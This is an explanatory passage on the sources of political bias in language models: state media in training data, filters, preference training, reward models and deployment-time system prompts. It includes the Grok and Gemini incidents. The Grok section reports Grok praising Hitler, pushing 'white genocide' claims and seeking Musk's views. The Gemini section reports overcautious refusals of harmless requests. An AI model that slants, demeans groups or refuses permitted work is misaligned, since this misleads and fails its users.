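Research on state-controlled media combines the two approaches by measuring what is in the data and then training on it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether governments that control the press also influence chatbots they don't control. For China, they collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central-government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long stretches of wording that matched these articles.

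About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the term. Only 12 percent of matches came from known government or news sites, because other pages had repeated the wording. A developer that excluded every official site would have kept most of this text.

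Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the developers' models could complete 20-word phrases typical of the state text when given the first ten words. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the Chinese web in general, so their training data probably included the state text.

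The team continued training Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. One version got scripted articles, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics from similar dates, and a third got random Chinese web pages that matched neither set. All then went through the same post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons.

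After training on 64,000 articles, the scripted version called China a democratic country when asked "Is China an autocracy?", while the version trained on random web pages still called it autocratic. But all three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government to some extent, so part of the effect came from Chinese writing in general. The comparison with unscripted news is better evidence of the scripts' own effect, because they made a difference even when the topics and dates were similar.

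### Why the language of the question matters

The scripted articles affected answers in Chinese the most. They also affected answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. The effect was larger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in Korean. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should depend on the language of the question.

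Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into the same language, and had nine research assistants choose which was kinder to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. When an AI model judged the answers, it chose the answer to the Chinese question more often for larger models, at 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Questions that real users asked produced the same pattern.

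The researchers extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In the countries with the freest press, local-language answers were about as favourable as English ones or slightly more critical. The models in the published tests are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that the memory test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country test gave the same results on the newest models in 2026.

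Differences between languages can have other causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even apart from scripted text. A model may also infer from the language what the user wants to hear, much as the answers of Törnberg and Schimmel's models shifted when the user claimed to be a Republican. And a developer may have post-trained the model more thoroughly in English. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone and base their case on the combination. The weakest step in their argument is the inference from a modified Llama 2 to commercial models whose training outsiders cannot inspect.

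A difference between answers in two languages also can't show which answer is biased. These tests compare other languages with English, but English text has its own sources and omissions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of a sample of pages from the English dataset C4. Servers in India, which has many millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as those in the United States.

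Sources also differ in how favorably they describe a group. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A model whose original version was trained on C4 also associated Jewish people with good qualities more often than it did Arabs, but Dodge and colleagues did not show that the difference in C4 caused this.

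Government text may matter more in languages with less writing online. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used web dataset, for pages from state-run or state-funded news outlets. These made up 17.8 percent of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. In both languages, more than half of these pages came from outlets under government control. In Chinese, state-run or state-funded outlets made up only 0.2 percent of pages. This is lower than Waight and colleagues' figure, at least partly because Li and colleagues counted only the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere.

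State funding doesn't always mean state control. The shares were also high in Māori and in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those pages came from editorially independent public broadcasters. In Uyghur, where data is already scarce, a developer that removed the state-controlled outlets would lose about a tenth of its data.

State media's share of all English pages is tiny and fell from 0.36 percent in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025, but controlled outlets grew from 39 to 93 percent of those state media pages. Part of that rise may reflect the labels, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings newly count American government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. The researchers attribute the latest jump to publishers that told crawlers not to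 collect their pages. Independent outlets did this much more often, and their pages fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far less.

### What filters take out

Developers' data filters change the proportions again. Dodge and colleagues measured the effect of the word list used to filter C4 by rebuilding the dataset without it. The list was originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed about 30 million documents from C4. When the researchers sorted a sample of these by topic, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

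The list removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in English typical of Hispanic Americans, but 6.2 percent of those in English typical of white Americans. The dialect labels are approximate because a program trained on tweets assigned them. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed documents, 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

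The word list explains only a smaller part of the imbalance in C4, though. According to the researchers' labels, 0.07 percent of the finished dataset is in African American English. Based on the removal rates, the share would have been about 0.11 percent without the list. Most of the scarcity must therefore come from the web itself, the other filters or errors in the labels.

Quality classifiers select text in a less obvious way. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The filter is trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text, and it scores new pages by how closely they resemble the first group. The researchers ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers, whose locations they could match with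 census data.

This study is the source of the finding that such filters favour wealthy, educated, urban areas. Larger schools also scored higher, but each effect was modest. For instance, a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree was associated with a one-point rise in the average score. Together, the measured traits of schools and places explained only 14 percent of the variation. Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while writing in the first or second person scored 5 points lower.

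Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English-language exam, the score depended far more on the assigned topic than on the examiners' grade.

A filter of this kind could also shift the political balance without any rule about politics. If it ranks newspaper prose above blogs, and left-leaning text comes more often from newspapers, the share of left-leaning text should grow. The OLMo 2 figures fit this idea, since the more heavily filtered late-stage data had 3.1 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 2.8 in the main data. But the difference is small, and the two sets also drew on different sources. Training data that includes pages popular on Reddit also reflects the choices of the site's users, 43 percent of whom called themselves liberal in 2016 and 19 percent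 conservative.

Newer filters often select pages by educational value instead. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scores the rest. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes using Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rate 100,000 pages this way for an Arabic model. One company's idea of a good page can therefore influence another company's model in another language.

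Classifiers that score how educational a text is still respond partly to its style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a text to sound like Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training data. Classifiers also learn accidental features of their examples. In one test for *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the examples of good text happened to be short, so the classifier rated short texts more highly. The GPT-3 filter favoured long ones. Gururangan and colleagues' findings therefore can't be assumed to apply to the filters of 2026, which may favour other groups.

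Some developers filter more lightly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text, uses a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold to remove only noisy pages. Its documentation describes each filter.

### Data or intervention?

A critic can blame a filter's skew on either the data or the developer, depending on the question. The filter is part of the data when the question is how a model became biased, but it is the developer's intervention when the question is who is responsible, because a person could have chosen another rule. Gururangan and colleagues argue that even a routine quality filter implies a value judgment about whose language is worth including.

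The effect of a word list is easier to measure than that of a quality classifier. The C4 list can be switched off, and one can see exactly what it did by looking at the 30 million documents it removed. A quality classifier often can't simply be switched off, because a developer that can use only a tenth of its pages has to choose them somehow. In that case, one can compare two ways of selecting pages, but there is no unselected version to compare them with.

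Developers choose filters deliberately, but a filter's political effect may be an accident that nobody has measured, so the popular complaint that developers add politics on purpose also fits filters poorly. A developer is still responsible if it learns of the effect and does nothing. For example, once a company knows that government-controlled outlets supply a tenth of its Uyghur text, leaving that share unchanged is a deliberate choice.

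The remedies differ as well. A developer can publish its filters, as the makers of Olmo and the Common Pile do, but it can't let users turn them off. The filters are applied before training, and a model can't restore documents it wasn't trained on. A user can paste in a missing document or ask for a neglected view, but only if they already know what is missing.

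## What training on preferred answers contributes

Pretraining trains a model to match the proportions in its training text, and post-training then shifts it toward the answers its developer rewards. For a common kind of reward training, a formula gives the combined result. Taken at face value, the formula splits a chatbot's lean into a part from the data and a part from the people who rated the answers.

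### How ratings change the odds

Suppose the city model has finished pretraining, and 70 percent of its answers favour the congestion charge. The developer shows raters pairs of answers, one for the charge and one against, and asks which is better. A standard way to turn their choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

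P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the gap is one point, raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time.

The developer then trains the model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for departing from its old probabilities. The weight of the penalty is a number called β (beta), and the larger it is, the closer the model has to stay to its starting point. The best possible trade-off gives each answer

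new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when one compares two answers. In log-odds, the two influences simply add:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in reward) / β.

In the city example, the data contributes ln(70/30), or +0.85, to the log-odds of an answer in favour of the charge. If answers against the charge earn one point more than answers in favour and β is 0.5, the ratings contribute −1/0.5, or −2. The total is −1.15, so the share of answers in favour falls from 70 to about 24 percent.

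The choice of β matters as much as the ratings. With β at 2, the same ratings would lower the share of favourable answers only to 59 percent, and with β at 0.1 they would lower it to about one in 10,000. A developer who picks β to keep training stable therefore also decides how much weight the raters' opinion of the charge gets relative to the web data. With β at 0.5, a 60 percent majority of raters preferring the answers against the charge is enough to cancel the data's 70 to 30 lean.

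*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Because the reward multiplies the old probability, an answer the old model almost never gives needs a very large reward to become common.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains the chat model directly on the pairs of answers. It aims at the same result as training with a reward model, but the reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training much simpler and more stable. With either method, real training only approximates the ideal outcome that the formula describes.

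### Example answers come first

The "old" model in the formula is usually a base model that has already been trained on example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured this step separately from training on preferences. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, first on examples and then on preferences. During training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

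The examples changed the models' stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and it was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely changed the neutral share and raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts matched the stances in the examples. Among the relevant texts the researchers sampled, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

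Training on popular preference data usually changed stances much less. With one such dataset, no stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points under any of three algorithms, although one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal to none, which understates the 27-point increase. They attribute the small effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair mostly took similar stances and differed in style. In the formula, both sides of an issue then receive nearly the same reward, so the ratings add almost nothing to the log-odds.

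To test this explanation, the researchers built pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they always marked the supportive answer as preferred, direct preference optimization raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only partway toward opposition, because it had rarely given such answers before. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, hardly changed the model's stance on immigration in either case, though lowering β allowed larger shifts. Raters can therefore change a model's politics, but mainly when the answers they compare differ politically.

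### What reward models inherit

The formula also treats the reward as if it came only from raters, but developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with leanings that didn't come from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how many of these leanings survive training on raters' preferences in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

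One study examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. Each scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

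The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma group did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. These differences were medium-sized and already present in the Llama and Gemma base models.

The team then trained its own reward models on the same preferences, varying only the underlying language model. On one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training.

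These were small models, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is not a position on any policy. Still, the finding undermines the formula's division between the effects of web text and of raters. Suppose that 0.3 of the one-point gap against the congestion charge came from the reward model's own pretraining. Then 0.6 of the 2 units of log-odds that the formula attributes to raters would come from web text. Another company might even have selected that text, since a developer can build its reward model on somebody else's language model.

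Reward models can also lean politically even when nobody has rated political statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preferences gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing the political content they could find. These models also scored the left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

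The lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and it reversed on taxes. Fulay and colleagues looked for word patterns that false statements might share with right-leaning ones, but these patterns explained little of the effect, and the researchers did not identify the cause. Associations from pretraining are a plausible cause, but Christian and colleagues' evidence for inheritance concerns broad values, not party politics.

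### Seven models before and after

Some of the most direct evidence that post-training can create bias concerns countries. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open models. Meta, Google and the French company Mistral made three of them, and four Chinese companies made the others.

Bladon and Bent gave the models short accounts of clashes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the aircraft strayed by accident. They asked each model which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably, and it had to answer A or B each time. They used 28 pairs of countries, swapped the order in which the countries appeared, and ran the test in English, French and Chinese. Their main results use only the 31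 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, because a model that chooses the same country for both is probably reacting to the wording.

They expressed the results in log-odds, with positive numbers favouring China. These are the scores of the Chinese companies' models in English:

| Model | Developer | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
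| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. If moving against China counts as moving toward the Western side, six of the seven models, all but Yi, shifted toward their maker's side.

Seven models are too few to say much about developers in general. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur 12.5 percent of the time (p = 0.125), so the count alone doesn't rule out chance. A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives p = 0.032. But two of the six shifts rest on doubtful measurements of the base model. Mistral's base version gave A and B a combined probability of only 0.04 percent in English, and GLM's may already have had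 some instruction training.

Models that shifted toward their maker's country also didn't always end up favouring it. Only Qwen clearly favoured China, while the other Chinese chat models were near neutral or somewhat against it. Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on France in English and favoured France only when the testers wrote in French, at +0.45. Prompts in Chinese made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China, but they had a similar effect on the base models, and Bladon and Bent found no significant difference between the effects on the two groups.

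Qwen's preference persisted through several checks. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score on the "more justified" question from +3.09 to +1.37. Among invented countries, the model rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, so it was not just repeating facts about China. But when Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its log-odds fell to +0.84 and its final choices split almost evenly.

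The base models' results are harder to interpret, because a score near zero may mean that a model has no preference or that making it choose between A and B fails to reveal one. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this, and they don't claim to know which part of post-training moved the models. Their title goes further than their evidence, since post-training also uses data, and as WildChat and Alpaca show, machines may have written much of that data. All the models were small, at about 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers probably have the strongest preferences.

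### Neutral answers, partisan structure

In six of Bladon and Bent's seven model families, the chat model distinguished more sharply between countries than the base model did. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found nearly the reverse for American party politics, using the base and chat versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Tam gave both versions 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences on political, historical, scientific or everyday subjects. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by saying it would be a disaster for the American people, and it wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat model described the Medicare proposal, and it called abortion a complex and sensitive topic before setting out arguments on both sides. The base model took whichever side the opening words suggested, and post-training taught the chat model to describe the dispute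 instead.

Tam also measured this change inside the model, using a probe from earlier work. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This one was trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and it gives a direction in that activity that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Along this direction, the base model's scores for the 84 prompts had a range of 1.753, compared with about 0.4 for the chat model.

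The partisan structure was still there, though. In the earlier work, pushing the chat model's internal activity along the partisan direction had changed the stances it expressed. Tam now pushed along narrower components, such as one associated with progressive advocacy. The base model's text shifted in that direction, while the chat model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan content from the output without deleting it. The earlier result suggests that the disconnection is only partial, and Tam accepts that the neutrality is fragile. Revealing one's politics to the model might have a similar effect to the artificial push, which would fit the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel produced with one sentence about the asker.

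Another weakness of the internal comparison is that the probe came from the chat model, so Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. The base model's text is better evidence because its continuations visibly take sides, but it comes from a single small model.

Post-training can make a model's estimates more consistent but also more biased. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares base and chat models that estimate how groups of people would judge something. In general, the chat models' estimates varied much less. But for one group, the systematic error of Ministral 3 14B was 0.017 in the base version and 0.092 in the chat version.

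Tam suggests that so many other studies find a lean to the left because they use forced-choice tests. These tests keep a model from the balanced answer it would otherwise give, and the choices it makes instead happen to match positions that the tests count as progressive. That may explain some quiz results, but it can't explain all the evidence, because the chat models that Rozado tested also leaned left when they could write freely.

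### Base, chat and deliberately slanted models

Rozado's comparison covered 20 chat models, 6 base models and 2 experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had further training on politically skewed text. When he combined his four measures into one score, every base model scored as less biased than the least biased chat model. The two experimental models were the furthest from the centre.

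This order suggests that post-training strengthens a mild lean from the training data. But if incoherent answers hide part of the base models' lean, as Rozado suspects, post-training might be neutral and only make that lean easier to measure.

The effect of preference training is clearer in models that researchers slanted on purpose. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used it to steer Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B toward a chosen ideology while training only a small fraction of their parameters. They had a large Llama model write pairs of opposing answers based on posts from Truth Social for the right-leaning version and from left-leaning Reddit forums for the left-leaning one. In one right-leaning pair about judging sources, the preferred answer relied on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one on outlets such as the New York Times and BBC News.

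Slanting a model this way takes few resources, but that is weak evidence of how commercial chatbots came to lean left, because PoliTune's pairs were designed to differ politically and most of the ordinary pairs that Bhatia and colleagues examined did not differ in that way.

### Why the studies disagree about the source

Other researchers attribute bias more firmly to pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed social stereotypes through more than 780 saved stages of model training. They compared the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences, such as one saying Italy is full of lazy people and another saying it is full of diligent people. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7 percent of pretraining and then levelled off. Post-training changed it only slightly, and only for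 some kinds of stereotype. The preference also tended to be stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training text.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise reports that models with the same pretraining had more similar cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment) than models that had learned from the same instructions and answers.

Both studies can be right about their own subjects without contradicting Bladon and Bent. A stereotype is largely an association between words, and next-token prediction teaches such associations directly. Web text contains no such direct associations for an invented clash between two countries, so post-training can probably influence the model's verdict more.

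The studies also use different tests. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences works on both base and chat models, but A-or-B questions work poorly on some base models. A lean already present in the base model could therefore look stable in a sentence test but new in an A-or-B test. Post-training also teaches chat models to present several views in free text, so the same chat model could look more neutral than its base version in Tam's test but more partisan on a quiz.

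Model size limits all these comparisons. Bladon and Bent's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and the largest that Yahia and colleagues followed had 13 billion. Rozado tested large commercial chat models, but their developers don't release the base versions, so nobody outside those companies can measure how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's lean appeared during post-training.

The researchers also use "source" in different senses. The city model might have log-odds of +0.85 after pretraining and +1.85 after post-training. Two researchers could agree on these numbers and still name different sources, one choosing the data because the lean first appeared there and the other choosing post-training because it contributed more to the lean's final size. In the earlier example, where the ratings contributed −2, post-training determined the direction of the final lean and the data only made it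 milder.

The findings on Olmo 3 fit an account in which both base training and post-training contribute to political lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version already leaned the same way as the chat version. They also found that political documents were more lopsided in two post-training sets than in the base-training data, with about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in one set and 4.5 in the other. For American left-right politics, the most likely explanation is that the base-training data creates a mild lean and post-training often strengthens it in verdicts, while making longer answers more balanced. The case that post-training creates the lean is stronger for attitudes to China, but it depends heavily on Qwen.

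### Intended and unnoticed slant

A political lean that appears in post-training may still be accidental. PoliTune chose answers for their politics, but ordinary raters may find an answer clearer or more reasonable when it matches their own outlook. Rozado adds that they may choose the answers they think their employer wants.

A small preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose answers from one political side 55 percent of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good, a tendency they might not notice when looking back over their own choices. The reward gap is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A model that was evenly divided between the two sides would shift to 60 to 40 with β at 0.5, and to 88 to 12 with β at 0.1.

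A slant can also arise without any rater. A model trained on WildChat picks up GPT-3.5's tendency to answer neutrally, and one trained on Alpaca picks up a tendency to agree. The neutral answers may be intentional, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for them in their published guidance.

Qwen's shift toward China could be the result of a deliberate policy or a side effect of training the model to be helpful or cautious. Bladon and Bent's data can't separate these explanations. Alibaba's instructions to raters and its example answers would be better evidence of intent than more test questions. A developer could check for preferences its raters hadn't noticed in themselves by showing them the same argument with the countries or parties swapped and seeing whether their ratings changed.

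## Instructions and blocks applied when the model is used

Retraining a model takes days or weeks. A company can change the model's answers the same day by changing the text that goes into it or comes out of it. It can do this with a system prompt, a hidden rewrite of the user's request or a blocking filter.

A system prompt affects a model's answers because the probability of each next word depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Post-training also teaches chat models to follow such instructions. Suppose a newspaper builds a chatbot on the city model, which favours the congestion charge in 60 percent of its answers, and adds the line "Be sceptical of official traffic figures." The share might fall to 40 percent, even though the line doesn't mention the charge and the model's parameters haven't changed.

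In a hidden rewrite, a program edits the user's request before the model receives it. If a user asks an image generator for "a surgeon at work", the program may change the request to "a female surgeon at work" without telling the user. Because the edit happens outside the model, testing the model alone would not reveal it.

A blocking filter withholds some answers, occasionally after the user has started reading them. It can bias what users read overall without rewording any answer. If a filter blocked half of the answers against the charge and none of those in favour, the favourable share of the answers users saw would rise from 60 to 75 percent.

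Someone can make any of these changes quickly by editing a few lines of text, a word list or a threshold, and can undo them just as quickly. This speed is also risky, because one employee can change the answers of a chatbot with millions of users before anyone has tested the edit.

### Instructions with side effects

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested how a system prompt affects what models write about people. The researchers told six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness. They put this information either in the system prompt or in the user's message, then asked for a 200-word description of every group. A program scored how negative each description was, and the researchers measured how much a group's score varied with who the user was said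 to be.

The descriptions varied more when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, for every model except GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest difference. It wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but that they draw on ideas from both left and right when the user's message gave the same information.

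The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as the allocation of donated organs. In one scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D for a user who said they were Black. When the same information was in the system prompt instead, the model swapped B and C and gave its reasons in an imitation of Black American slang.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, though, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message didn't. That extra instruction may account for much of the difference. Even so, an operator could easily write it with good intentions and get caricatures. Most parties see only the instructions they wrote, so there may be nobody who knows the full set, as Neumann and colleagues point out.

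### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that users discovered in February 2025 that Grok had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and thought the change would help. Babuschkin said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

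In tests that April, Grok had not gone back to naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used controls outside the prompt. Ordinary retraining could have had the same effect.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and cartoons. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to prevent employees from changing the prompts without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

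A day later, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suspects that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa also affected its answers about the Holocaust. But the evidence for that instruction is Grok's own description of its prompt, and models often make up such descriptions.

Publishing the prompts didn't prevent the next failure. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

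xAI attributed Grok's behavior to outdated instructions rather than the newly published ones. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored the outdated set, which stayed live for 16 hours. After experimenting with the wording, xAI blamed three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to join in with hateful posts when it should have declined to respond.

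Only one of the three lines mentions politics. A reviewer who checked the prompt for political views might have passed the other two, which would suit an ordinary retail chatbot. The premise that interventions "express" political views is therefore too narrow, because an instruction about tone can have political effects that its author never considered. Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so the public couldn't have caught the problem either.

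Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. No published instruction explained this lean. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the published prompt asked for sources representing all sides. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and looked for its company's instead. On 15 July, xAI tried to correct the lean by adding an instruction to the system prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

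The New York Times tested the prompts' effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive published versions. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that a version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, was more neutral.

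This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of two companies' chatbots, because the reporters deliberately varied the prompt. But it covers only the prompts that xAI published, and the July failure came from an unpublished one. The movement in both directions also suggests that a prompt is a crude tool. Musk expressed a similar view in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He described spending several hours on the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model underneath.

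### Correcting a skew in Gemini's pictures

Google was trying to avoid a different bias when it added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Image generators had often shown the same kind of person, and Google wanted a range. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts that within three weeks users were sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google then turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

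Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

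In the popular account, Google silently added words about ethnicity and gender to users' requests. Raghavan's statement neither confirms this nor rules it out. Google had built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2, so the chatbot could have reworded requests before passing them on. But the "tuning" Raghavan described could also mean further training of either model. Users saw the same pictures in either case and had to rely on Google's explanation of the cause.

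Whichever method Google used, some people saw a correction of biased data and others saw a new bias. A simple rewrite shows why both descriptions can be right. Suppose an image model shows a woman in 20 percent of its pictures of surgeons, and the developer wants 50 percent. If the app adds "female" to a share *x* of requests, the new share of women is

*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*),

which equals 0.5 when *x* is 0.375. The app should therefore alter three requests in eight.

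The rewrite introduces a bias of 30 points relative to the training data. When the training data is the baseline, any intervention that offsets a skew in it counts as a bias.

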